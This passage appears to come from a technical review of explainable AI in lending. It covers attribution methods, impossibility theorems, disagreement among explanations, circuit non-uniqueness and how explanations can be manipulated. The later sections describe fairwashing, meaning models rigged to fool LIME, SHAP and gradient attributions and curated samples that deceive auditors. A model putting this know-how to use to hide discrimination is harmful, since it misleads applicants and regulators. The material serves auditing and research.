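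|---|---|
| Gradient | Points immediately around the input |
| SmoothGrad | The input with small random shifts |
| Integrated Gradients | Points on the line from zero to the input |
| KernelSHAP and LIME | The input with some features set to zero |
| Occlusion | The input with one feature set to zero |

Their "no free lunch" theorem limits how widely any such fit can be accurate. Let d be the smallest worst-case error, over all inputs, that any explanation of the permitted kind could achieve. However accurate an explanation is on one neighbourhood of an input, its error reaches at least d on another neighbourhood of the same input. One such neighbourhood is the line from the input to the point where the explanation's error is largest, because the error there is at least d by definition.

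Model C from the credit-use example shows the choice. Its score rises from 0 to 0.2 as credit use goes from 0 to 0.2, then falls to −1 at a credit use of 1. A line with a slope of +1 matches the model exactly from 0 to 0.2, but at 1 it gives 1 instead of −1. A line with a slope of −1 is right at 0 and 1 but off by 0.4 at 0.2. The best single line for the whole range is off by up to 0.2, so d is 0.2. If the model were a straight line, d would be 0 and the theorem would set no limit.

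The man deciding whether to start using his card needs the line that fits up to 0.2. To find out what would happen if he used his whole limit, he needs the line that is right at both ends.

Han and colleagues recommend gradients and SmoothGrad for continuous features, and KernelSHAP, LIME and Occlusion for yes-or-no features. They find none of the eight methods suitable for features with several categories. They judge a method by whether it can recover a model that is already as simple as the explanation. They add that, within each type of data, the neighbourhood should suit the context. The neighbourhood ought to be considered first, because model C's gradient is a reliable guide only up to 0.2, even though credit use is continuous.

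The choice of neighbourhood also determines which method does best in a comparison. Han and colleagues trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from national statistics and explained its predictions for 100 test cases. They then altered the features that each method had scored as least important. A smaller change in the prediction counted as a better result. When they set those features to zero, KernelSHAP, LIME, Occlusion and Integrated Gradients did best. When they added random noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. A lender should therefore look for a benchmark that alters inputs the way its own applicants might.

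With a language model, the analyst also has to decide which parts of the text can receive a share of the attribution. In Nguyen's example, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". Integrated Gradients attributes "noir" mostly to the French words already generated if they can receive shares, but mostly to "black" if the analyst holds those words fixed and lets only the prompt receive shares.

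Nguyen also measured the shares on 120 factual questions, allowing generated words to receive attribution. The model's earlier words received 29% of the attribution and the question 25%. The earlier words themselves depended on the question, so we can't conclude from its lower share that it mattered less.

### Shares of the output or the facts that settle it

Suppose a bank approves only people who have both a steady income and a clean payment record. It refuses an applicant who has a steady income but a bad payment record. The bad record alone guarantees the refusal, so the income is not part of the reason.

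SHAP still gives the income a nonzero attribution. If all four combinations of the two features are equally common, the average approval rate is 1/4. Revealing the income first raises the rate to 1/2, and revealing the record then lowers it to 0. If the record is revealed first, the rate drops to 0 and revealing the income changes nothing. Averaging each feature's effect over the two orders gives +1/8 for the income and −3/8 for the record.

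*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) defines when a feature is relevant to a model's output. A set of features is sufficient if keeping them at their current values guarantees the same output, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed from it. Otherwise, it is irrelevant.

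The applicant's income is irrelevant by this definition, but SHAP gives it a non-zero score. That score is defensible, because the income did count in the applicant's favour on average. The ranking in one of Huang and Marques-Silva's examples, which has four yes-or-no features, is harder to defend. In terms of loans, the bank approves anyone who has both of the first two features, as well as applicants with the patterns 0111 and 1010, where 1 means yes. It refuses an applicant with the pattern 0011.

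| Feature | Relevant to the refusal? | SHAP score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | −1/8 |
| 2 | Yes | −1/3 |
| 3 | No | +1/12 |
| 4 | Yes | 0 |

The minimal sufficient sets are {1, 2} and {2, 4}. Feature 4 is relevant because changing it together with feature 1 would get the applicant approved, while changing feature 1 alone would not. Its SHAP score is 0 only because its effects cancel out across the different orders in which features can be added. Feature 3, which belongs to neither set, gets a larger score.

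*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) had already reported functions for which exact Shapley values misrank features in this way. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such functions exist for any number of features above two or three. They argue that the functions are numerous, but their constructions don't show how common they are among models that lenders have trained on real data.

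A sufficient set can answer the question asked by the man who was refused a loan. If his income and debt form a sufficient set, no change to the sex on his form could have led to approval. If they don't, changing the sex alone might still have made no difference, even if sex is relevant, as with feature 4.

This certainty requires extra computation, because the guarantee covers every possible input. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, acknowledge that the complexity of the logical reasoning is a drawback. The guarantee can also make the sets larger than an applicant needs, because it covers combinations of features that no real person has. The sets list features without ranking them, so a lender who must say how much each feature contributed still needs something like SHAP.

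### An explanation much simpler than the model

The trade-offs so far concern explanations that score or select features. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) covers explanations of any form, including text, as long as they determine a predicted output for every input. An explanation is then a function g that stands in for the model f.

Rao measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a function. The theorem is that if K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a fixed constant, g and f differ on at least one input. This follows because if g and f agreed on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could not be larger than K(g).

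The guarantee is only that a much shorter explanation will be wrong for at least one input. Suppose a bank with ten million customers approves everyone who scores at least 45, except for 1,000 arbitrarily chosen customers. Specifying a typical list of exceptions takes about 14,700 bits. The explanation "The model approves scores of 45 or more" is far shorter, so it must be wrong for some customers, but for at most 1,000, or one in 10,000.

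Much larger errors are unavoidable for some functions. Rao argues that if a function gives a random yes or no to each input, any explanation much shorter than the full table of answers is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. Rao states the theorem for explanations up to nearly the table's full length, but the proof works only up to about 18% of it. But a lender's model is useful only because its outputs follow patterns, which a short explanation can describe.

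Rao concludes from the theorem that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible explanation error. Rao argues that the error of an understandable explanation stops being negligible as models grow more complex.

That last step doesn't follow. Rao's lower bound on the worst-case error is the smallest distance between the model's output at some input and any other possible output, and this doesn't grow with complexity. A single wrong case reaches the bound when the output is "approve" or "refuse", and the bound is 0 when the output is a score on a continuous scale. The bank with 1,000 exceptions could add more of them as it gained customers. Its model could then become arbitrarily complex while the short explanation stayed wrong for one customer in 10,000.

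A weaker conclusion holds. If a model is more complex than any text a person could read, no readable explanation can be exactly right about everything it does. Rao suggests that Article 13 of the EU's AI Act may contain a contradiction of this kind. But by Rao's own account, the article only requires a system to stay accurate and be transparent enough for users to interpret its output. It does not require an explanation that is correct on every input.

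### Everything a language model might write

Because a language model's outputs vary from run to run, a full explanation of its behaviour has to give the probability of each output. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can calculate all of these probabilities from it, to any precision. This definition covers only the model's outputs, so an explanation could meet it without describing how the model produced them.

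Let e be a completely faithful explanation of the model's outputs for the input x. For every output y, and measuring in bits, they prove that

−log Q(y|x) + L·|e| + 2·log(L·|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c.

The symbols mean:

- Q(y|x): the probability that the model outputs y when the input is x
- |e|: the number of characters in the explanation
- L: the largest number of bits needed to encode one character
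- C(y|x): the length of the shortest program that produces y from x
- c: a constant that is the same for every model, input and output

An output's surprisal under the model plus the length of the explanation can't be much less than the output's complexity. This also holds on average over the inputs and correct outputs in the model's environment. A good model has low average surprisal on correct outputs, so if those outputs are complex, the explanation must be long. Suzuki and Wang conclude that a complex environment, good performance, a readable explanation and complete faithfulness can't all coexist.

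The inequality holds because a completely faithful explanation helps compress the output. Anyone who has it can calculate the probabilities and give likely outputs short codes, so encoding y takes about −log Q(y|x) bits. The explanation and the code together form a program that produces y from x, so their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest such program. The extra logarithm accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation ends.

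Suppose the shortest program for a poem is 2,000 bits long, and a model recites the poem almost every time someone asks for it, so the surprise is close to 0. At 8 bits per character, and ignoring the constant, a completely faithful explanation needs about 250 characters, enough to contain the poem in compressed form. "The model has memorised this poem" is short and true, but it isn't completely faithful, because nobody could work out the poem's words from it.

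The limit applies to each input separately, so it still holds when the explanation covers only a single request. But it never requires an explanation much longer than the output itself, because a program can always produce y by storing it, so C(y|x) is at most the length of y plus a constant. If the output is only "approve" or "refuse", C(y|x) is at most a constant and the inequality sets no real limit.

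### What a regulator can still require

Suzuki and Wang conclude that AI governance should assume explanations are always incompletely faithful, and that developers should explain the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use. This advice is sensible for systems that write long texts, but "always" is too strong, because a linear scoring model's formula is a short and completely faithful explanation of it. A regulator also cannot use the inequality to find out which systems it affects, because, as Suzuki and Wang say, there is little hope of computing the complexity of a real environment.

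An incomplete explanation can be true or false. If the model would have approved a woman with the same finances, a letter that gives the man's low income as a reason and doesn't mention sex is incomplete, while a letter stating that sex made no difference is false. Neither letter is completely faithful in Suzuki and Wang's sense, but their theorem doesn't justify sending the false one.

Neither theorem rules out a short, true account of one decision. For example, "The model would also have refused a woman with the same finances" is one sentence, however complex the model is. For a language model, the sentence would compare two approval rates instead. But neither theorem helps the man find out which such sentence is true, and Bilodeau and colleagues' result still limits what he can infer from an attribution.

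Rao's proposal for purpose-specific explanation requirements fits such cases better than the three-way impossibility. A regulator would specify which inputs an explanation must cover, how much error it may have, what form it should take and how complex it may be. For a refused applicant, the explanation could be required to cover versions of his own form with one entry changed, and to make no errors about whether they would be approved. Rerunning the model on those versions would check the explanation.

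An auditor could consider all of the bank's applications and allow a short rule to be wrong on up to 1% of them. As in the earlier search for a change in the score, if 299 random checks find no disagreement, the auditor can be 95% confident that the rule meets this standard. The rule may still be wrong about the man who complained, so his case needs a separate check.

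## Checking whether a different explanation fits equally well

Suppose the man's refusal letter names his debt as the main reason. The letter might have named his income instead if the bank had used another attribution method, or had retrained its model on the same data with a different random seed. If the model is a neural network, researchers who look inside it may find several groups of neurons that each seem to account for the refusal. These alternatives have different causes, so each needs its own check.

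### Different methods on one model

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee recalled a refused loan where a bankruptcy made refusal more likely according to one explanation and less likely according to another.

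Nearly all of them thought that the raw scores of different methods weren't comparable, so the study compares top features, their order and their signs instead. Suppose SHAP and LIME explain the same refusal like this:

- SHAP: debt −6, income −4, payment record +3, account age −1
- LIME: income −5, debt −3, account age −2, payment record −1

The study's six measures give these results, with the first four applied to the top three features:

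| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top features that appear in both lists | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | Share that appear in both at the same position | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that appear in both with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | The two full rankings, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical) | 0.6 |
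| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of all feature pairs in the same order | 4/6 |

Depending on the measure, someone could describe these two explanations as mostly agreeing or as not agreeing at all.

Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to six methods on four datasets. One of their models was a neural network that predicted defendants' scores on COMPAS, a tool for rating the risk of reoffending. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rank correlation was negative for several defendants. On news articles, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1. Some pairs, such as the gradient and SmoothGrad, agreed consistently, as one would expect if methods differ mainly in the neighbourhood they use.

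Participants in the study also saw pairs of conflicting explanations and were asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

Explanation methods still disagree about which features matter most. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features, but LIME's top feature, home ownership, came eleventh under SHAP. The system passed only the top four features to the language model that wrote the explanation, so the choice of method would decide whether an applicant read about home ownership. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that explanation methods agree on them. This gives the lender more consistent explanations, but it changes the model and doesn't show which explanation of the original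 model was right.

A better first step is to check whether the methods were measuring the same thing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces many disagreements to choices such as the baseline and the value that replaces a missing feature. If the disagreement disappears when the bank makes the same choices for both methods, neither method was wrong. If it remains, the bank can rerun the model with the disputed feature changed, in this case by scoring the same application without the bankruptcy.

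Agreement between explanation methods is only modest evidence that an explanation is correct. *XALIGN* (2026) found that several methods gave similar patterns on German credit data, and treats this as a sign that the explanation isn't an artefact of one technique, but not as proof. That seems right, since methods can all miss the same thing, as with the rejected railway-card photo, where all four methods agreed but none would have helped.

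### Equally accurate models

Suppose the loan form records both declared income and payroll income, which almost always match. One model gives 3 points per €1,000 of declared income and 1 point per €1,000 of payroll income. Another has these weights reversed. The two models give nearly everyone the same score, but the features' order of importance is reversed. Random choices during training can decide which model the bank ends up with.

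Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that this limits any ranking of features by their overall importance, such as their average absolute SHAP values. They consider three properties that a ranking might have:

- Faithful: it agrees with each model's importance scores.
- Stable: it is the same for every model.
- Decisive: for any two features, it puts one above the other.

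If two models in the class order some pair of features differently, no ranking can be faithful, stable and decisive at once. To prove this, suppose model f scores feature j above feature k, and model f′ scores k above j. A decisive ranking has to put one of them above the other, and a stable ranking has to use the same order for both models. If that order puts j above k, the ranking isn't faithful to f′. If it puts k above j, the ranking isn't faithful to f.

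As printed, the definition of "faithful" requires the ranking to put j above k whenever the model scores j higher. A faithful ranking must therefore put j first for f and k first for f′, so faithfulness and stability conflict even without requiring decisiveness. Allowing ties wouldn't resolve the conflict, because a tie would be unfaithful to both models.

The trade-off is three-way only if "faithful" means just that the ranking never puts j above k when the model scores k higher. The proof still works under this definition, but any two of the properties can now hold together. Ranking the features by each model's own scores violates only stability, listing them alphabetically violates only faithfulness, and declaring j and k tied violates only decisiveness.

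Only some uses of a ranking require it to be stable under retraining. The man's refusal came from a single model, so that model's ranking is the relevant one for his letter, even if retraining would reverse it. Stability matters to an analyst who wants to say that payroll income predicts repayment better than declared income, and to a bank that retrains every month and has to explain why its letters keep changing.

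### How often retraining changes the ranking

If two features are exactly interchangeable in the data, swapping their roles in any model gives an equally accurate model with their scores swapped. Real features are rarely that symmetrical, so how often rankings flip has to be measured.

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 gradient-boosted models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. Gradient boosting builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about which feature mattered more. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

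The paper calls 68% a conservative estimate because a sample of 20 models can miss some unstable pairs. But looking for the worst pair in each dataset raises the figure. A pair with a true flip rate of 5% has about a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold in a sample of 20, so a dataset with dozens of such pairs could easily count as unstable by chance. The figure also doesn't measure how often the features that flipped were important.

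They also estimate how lopsided the scores of two correlated features become under gradient boosting. Whichever feature the first tree uses takes the signal that the two share. What is left of the other feature has only 1 − ρ² of its original variance, where ρ is the correlation. The model should therefore rely on the first feature more by a factor of

1/(1 − ρ²),

which is 2.8 at ρ = 0.8 and 5.3 at ρ = 0.9. The paper's own measurements don't fit this well. At ρ = 0.9, the trees used the favoured feature only 1.3 to 2.5 times as often, depending on their depth. The formula is best read as an account of why one feature gets ahead, and the theorem doesn't depend on it.

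### Averaging over models, and its price

Caraker and colleagues recommend training about 25 models and averaging each feature's importance. On synthetic data with a correlation of 0.9, this cut the rate at which correlated features swapped places from 18.7% to 3.7%. But if two features are interchangeable, their averages converge toward a tie as the number of models grows, so the ranking no longer shows which matters more. The average also describes the training procedure rather than the particular model that refused the man, so his letter should explain this if it includes the average.

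One suggested way to decide which pairs of features to treat as tied is to train at least five models and divide the average difference between the two features' scores by its standard error. If the result, Z, is below 1.96, the order of the two features is unreliable.

A higher Z is stronger evidence that the average difference isn't zero, but individual models can still disagree about the order. By the paper's formula, the share of models with the opposite order is about Φ(−Z/√M), where M is the number of models and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. At Z = 1.96, this is 19% with five models and 35% with 25. Both are far more than the paper's figure for pairs that pass, which is 2.5% plus a correction.

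A simpler method is to count how many retrained models put income above debt. If 20 out of 20 do, the bank can be 95% confident that fewer than 14% of such models would reverse the order.

A report can also leave out a tie that is present in the scores. Xu, Tao and Tan (2026), in *Automorphism-Induced Non-Canonicity in Top-k Explanations of Graph Neural Networks*, studied a model that predicts from a molecule's structure whether it causes mutations. Some molecules have two nitro groups in symmetrical positions. The model can't tell these groups apart, and Integrated Gradients gave them equal scores. But the usual report lists only the ten highest-scoring bonds, and for 6 of 25 such molecules it showed just one of the two groups. Which one it showed depended on the order in which the software stored the bonds. Reporting all the equivalent bonds fixed this and added an average of 0.43 bonds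 per molecule. A letter limited to four reasons has the same problem if the fourth and fifth are tied.

### Several mechanisms in one network

Attributions relate a model's inputs to its outputs. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers look inside the network for a circuit, the set of parts that produces a behaviour, and for the algorithm it carries out. They often test whether the circuit reproduces the behaviour when it runs without the rest of the network.

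Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked how many explanations pass such tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 but not both, or by checking separately for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first".

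The network was small enough for the researchers to test every possible circuit, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. They found an average of 536 ways to read each of these circuits' neurons as logic gates consistent with the neurons' activations. They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network where changing the internal values had the effects each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, with a total of 159 ways to map them onto the network.

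Circuits that differ by even one connection count as different here, so these numbers overstate how many distinct explanations there are. But the two algorithms are different, and the tests gave no basis for choosing between them. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to four tasks.

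Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for the same problem in small language models. To answer one question, whose answer was Scar, the model first had to work out that the main character of *The Lion King* is Simba. Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a run where the model was asked only to name the main character. The model then answered "Simba". Across three models, such replacements made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing 12 random neurons never did.

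Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested every subset. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preference, so changing the model's answer in those cases required neither all 12 neurons nor one particular group of them. Such pairs were more common when the model was less confident in its original answer (13 of 15 cases, against 4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results.

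Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that the result can depend on how researchers intervene. Setting 12 neurons to zero cut a model's preference for the correct capital city by 27%. But replacing their activations with those from questions about other countries had almost no effect. The activations hardly varied between questions, so there was no evidence that these neurons carried information about any particular capital.

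### When different circuits do the same thing

Finding two circuits doesn't show that the network has two mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models that were copying sequences of tokens (words or word fragments), some common and some rare. The circuits for common and rare tokens had different connections, but the connections found with one group of tokens also worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections that most groups shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their method could detect a real difference, the researchers also trained small models to follow two different rules, and the method distinguished them.

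Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and treat several mechanisms as one. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) shows that a single circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour well while combining several mechanisms that handle different examples. To avoid this, researchers can group examples that the model seems to process alike and find a circuit for each group. In both cases, they can run each circuit on the inputs they used to find the others. If a circuit also works on those inputs, they have less reason to claim that the mechanisms differ.

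The answer also depends on the level of detail. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to a task than circuits made of larger components, but varied much more within the same task.

### Conditions that restore stability or uniqueness

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, make circuits less dependent on the examples used to find them. Their procedure deletes each example with probability p, runs the circuit search on what remains, and repeats this many times. It includes a component if more than a share τ of the searches would select it, excludes it if more than τ would leave it out, and otherwise makes no decision. With high confidence, the decisions it does make would stay the same after up to

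r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down,

additions, deletions or substitutions of examples. If p and τ are both 0.9, r is 4. The resulting circuits were up to 80% smaller than those from the ordinary search, and often more accurate on unfamiliar images.

This guarantees that the explanation is stable, but not that it is unique. A search that always returned the same one of the 85 XOR circuits would pass, even though the other 84 also fit.

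*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) gives conditions under which a sparse autoencoder's explanations are closer to unique. A sparse autoencoder describes a network's activations as combinations of a few concepts from a large learned dictionary. Suppose the dictionary has entries for "north", "east" and "north-east". An activation that points north-east could be described as "north-east" alone or as "north" and "east" together. The paper proves that even if every training run learned the same dictionary, the runs could still describe the same activations with different concepts.

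The ambiguity nearly disappears if the concepts that occur in the data are close enough to perpendicular, which rules out the compass example. The autoencoder must also reconstruct the activations accurately, and there must be plenty of data with varied combinations of concepts. Separate training runs then give nearly the same concepts and descriptions, apart from their order and signs. Researchers can measure how close to perpendicular the concepts are in a trained autoencoder. Agreement between runs doesn't establish that the network itself uses those concepts, but it would be hard to argue that it does if every run found different ones.

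### Claims that hold under every explanation

Having several explanations that fit can be harmless, depending on what someone wants to conclude. An engineer who only wants to change the model's answer from Scar to Simba can use any group of neurons that does it. Méloux and colleagues similarly argue that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts or controls the behaviour well enough.

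In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) apply this to feature rankings. Their rule is to assert only what all models with good performance agree on. In their example, they trained five neural networks on data in which two features, x₁ and x₂, played identical roles. Four ranked x₂ above x₁, so averaging the scores made x₂ look more important. The fifth, which was the second most accurate, reversed the order. All five ranked both features above x₃, and x₃ above x₄, so the rule keeps those comparisons but leaves the order of x₁ and x₂ open.

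The same rule works for the two income models. "Declared income mattered more than payroll income" is true of one model and false of the other. But if both of the man's recorded incomes rose by €1,000, either model would give him 4 more points, so he can act on that without knowing which one the bank uses. If only his recorded payroll income rose by that amount, he would gain 1 point under one model and 3 under the other, so he could rely on gaining at least 1.

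But the agreement has to cover everything that fits the evidence, not just the explanations someone happened to compute. Laberge and colleagues can check every sufficiently accurate model of some types, such as additive regression and random forests, but five neural networks are only a sample. In the earlier credit-use example, SHAP and Integrated Gradients agreed, but both gave the same attribution to two models even though using the card a little would raise the man's score in one and lower it in the other.

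## Checking whether an attribution can be made to mislead

The bank can also deliberately use an explanation to mislead the man. A bank whose model favours women would prefer attributions that show no role for sex. It can often get them without changing any real decision, because an attribution also depends on how the model treats inputs that never occur.

Suppose the form records sex as x₁, with 1 for men and 0 for women. It also has a customer code, x₂, which is 1 for every man and 0 for every woman, so all real data satisfy x₁ = x₂. Leaving aside the other features, the bank's model is −10x₁, which takes 10 points from men. Now consider the models

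f(x₁, x₂) = (λ − 10)x₁ − λx₂

for different numbers λ. When x₁ = x₂, the terms with λ cancel, so every version gives every customer the same score as the original. The attributions differ, though. With a woman as the baseline, SHAP and Integrated Gradients both give a man these numbers:

| λ | Attribution to sex | Attribution to customer code | Real difference between men and women |
|---|---|---|---|
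| 0 | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| 10 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| 15 | +5 | −15 | −10 |

Each attribution is correct for its own version of the model. With λ = 10, the model doesn't use the sex entry, but the customer code has the same effect. Changing only the sex entry in that version doesn't change the score, because the code stays the same. The test therefore pairs a woman's sex with a man's code, a combination no customer has. Changing both entries changes the score by 10 points in every version.

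### Altering the input

The best-known demonstrations of manipulation date from 2017 to 2020, and the first altered the input instead of the model. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, took 512 photographs that a network had classified correctly and changed each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels, which people can hardly see. The predicted labels stayed the same, but the attributions moved, in one case from a truck to a cloud above it. Even after random changes of this size, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels were still in the top 1,000. That figure overstates the effect of random noise, because the overall shape of the attribution map changed little.

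In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) went further and chose the new explanation in advance. For example, they altered a picture of a dog so that its attribution map matched that of a cat picture. They tried 100 images with each of six explanation methods, and the classification never changed.

Dombrowski and colleagues argue that gradient attributions can be manipulated because of curvature. The inputs that get the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a small step along it can greatly change the gradient's direction. Suppose a model's output is the larger of x₁ and x₂. The inputs (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01) both give 1.01, but the gradient is (1, 0) at the first and (0, 1) at the second. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that, for smooth networks, the gradient's direction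 changes by at most the surface's greatest curvature times the distance travelled along it.

Ghorbani and colleagues stress that the gradient gives the correct slope at both inputs, so the fragility comes from the network. They also found that smaller images were harder to attack, which fits their analysis, in which fragility grows with the number of features. A loan form has far fewer features than a photograph, and the applicant knows what he wrote, so he has less reason to worry about this kind of manipulation than about a change to the model.

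### Altering the model

*Fairwashing* (2019) named the practice of presenting an unfair model as fair through its explanations. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed that this could work even for classifiers that decided on race or sex alone. LIME and SHAP use altered rows of data that differ enough from real rows for software to tell them apart. The disguised classifiers discriminated on real rows and used a harmless decoy feature on the altered ones.

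The table gives the results on held-out data when the decoy was a single feature.

| Dataset | LIME no longer ranks race or sex first | SHAP no longer ranks race or sex first | Decisions that match the original when the target is SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The disguise changed no decisions when used against LIME, but against SHAP it changed the decision for one in five German credit applicants, so the bank would have had to give up some of the discrimination it was hiding. SHAP was also harder to fool with two decoy features, which displaced race as the top-ranked feature in only 67% of cases on COMPAS and 71% on Communities and Crime. Slack and colleagues attribute this to completeness, which tends to spread the attribution over several features when no single one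 accounts for the output.

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) proves a general version of the two-feature example. Suppose inputs have D features, but real data vary in only d independent directions. For any classifier, there is another that agrees with it on all real data and whose gradients approximate any chosen target. If gradients and targets are scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the mean squared error between them is at most d/D. This bound is strong for photographs, where d is probably far smaller than D. For a loan form with 20 features and 15 independent directions, the bound is 0.75 out of a possible 1, so it guarantees little about how closely the bank could match the gradients it wants.

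Researchers retrained image classifiers so that the attributions for every picture formed the number 42. The attributions scored about 0.8 for similarity to the target, where 1 means identical, and the classifiers' accuracy changed by about 0.2%. A single retrained model produced misleading attributions under three gradient-based methods, including Integrated Gradients.

They also give a credit example, in which a model puts a weight of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income. The bank adds a third feature, tax paid, which is always 40% of income, and then adds 1,000 × (0.4 × income − tax) to the model. This term is zero for every customer, but it changes the weights on income and tax to 400.1 and −1,000. Gender still has a weight of 0.9, which looks negligible beside them. A reader can undo this by adding the contributions of income and tax, which nearly cancel. This also works for sex and the customer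 code, whose attributions sum to −10 whatever λ is.

### Altering the records

More recent attacks can work without changing the model. *The Unseen Hand* (Khan and Khan, 2026) reassigned a model's scores among the people it scored, which keeps the overall distribution of scores the same. On data from 520 patients in Bangladesh, the gap between the sexes in positive diabetes predictions fell from 0.47 to about zero in the most effective setting, and the SHAP value for sex also fell to about zero.

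The attack is less reliable than these figures suggest. In the same setting, a fairness measure based on error rates moved from 0.03 to −0.26, further from its ideal value of 0. On German Credit data, the gap in positive predictions grew from −0.06 in five of the six reported settings.

If the bank uses the reassigned scores to decide loans, the gap between the sexes really has changed, although many people have someone else's score. If it only shows those scores to an auditor, they will contradict the decisions customers received.

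A bank could also choose which records the auditor sees, and fairness measures depend on the sample. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) describes an arms race between firms that use curated samples to fake compliance and auditors who try to detect it.

### What explanations and decisions can establish

A customer who has one decision and one explanation can check only whether the two fit his own case. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares him to someone turned away from a club by a bouncer who objects to his skin colour but blames his white shoes. He can see that his shoes are white, but not whether everyone in white shoes is turned away. Similarly, when a bank refuses an application because of the applicant's sex, there is always another rule that ignores sex and refuses the same application. The bank can give that rule as its reason, and the applicant can't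 tell from a single explanation that the bank used a different one.

Two applications can. If a man and a woman match on every legitimate feature but get different decisions, no rule based on those features fits both. To see how often such pairs turn up, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 neural networks on German Credit data and swapped entries between applicants. Swapping the entry for sex and marital status changed 0.27% of decisions. At that rate, an auditor needs about 1,700 pairs for a 99% chance of finding one. (The paper gives 2,555, which is the number for 99.9%.)

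Finding one pair proves that the model uses a forbidden feature, but finding none doesn't prove that it ignores them all. The auditor also has to decide which features are legitimate. If the auditor counts the customer code as legitimate, the version of the model with λ = 10 will never produce a pair. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) argues more generally that audits based on after-the-fact explanations are limited in what they can guarantee, though they can still be useful.

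Sometimes the bank gives the auditor a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the original. *Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) shows that even an honest surrogate understates unfairness if it makes errors at the same rates in both groups. Suppose the original approves 60% of women and 40% of men. The table compares two surrogates for it.

| Surrogate | Women's approvals it keeps | Women's refusals it reverses | Men's approvals it keeps | Men's refusals it reverses | Women and men it approves |
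|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% | 58% and 42% |
| Fairwashed | 80% | 5% | 95% | 20% | 50% and 50% |

The honest surrogate shrinks the gap from 20 points to 16. The other surrogate can hide the gap completely only by making different errors for women and men. FRAUD-Detect, the test that Shamsabadi and colleagues propose, checks for this difference using only the surrogate and the decisions that customers received. It doesn't rely on overall accuracy, because a fairwashed surrogate can be accurate too. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) found that such surrogates can even fit the decisions for customers who never asked for an explanation.

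The test limits how much a bank that knows about it can hide, but only if the threshold is strict. For one model of reoffending with a gap of 0.214 between groups, a loose threshold let a surrogate show no gap. Halving the threshold raised the smallest gap the surrogate could show to 0.107. A bank could therefore still hide half of a gap like this one. With a stricter threshold, honest banks would risk being accused, because their surrogates also make somewhat uneven errors.

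### What more access adds

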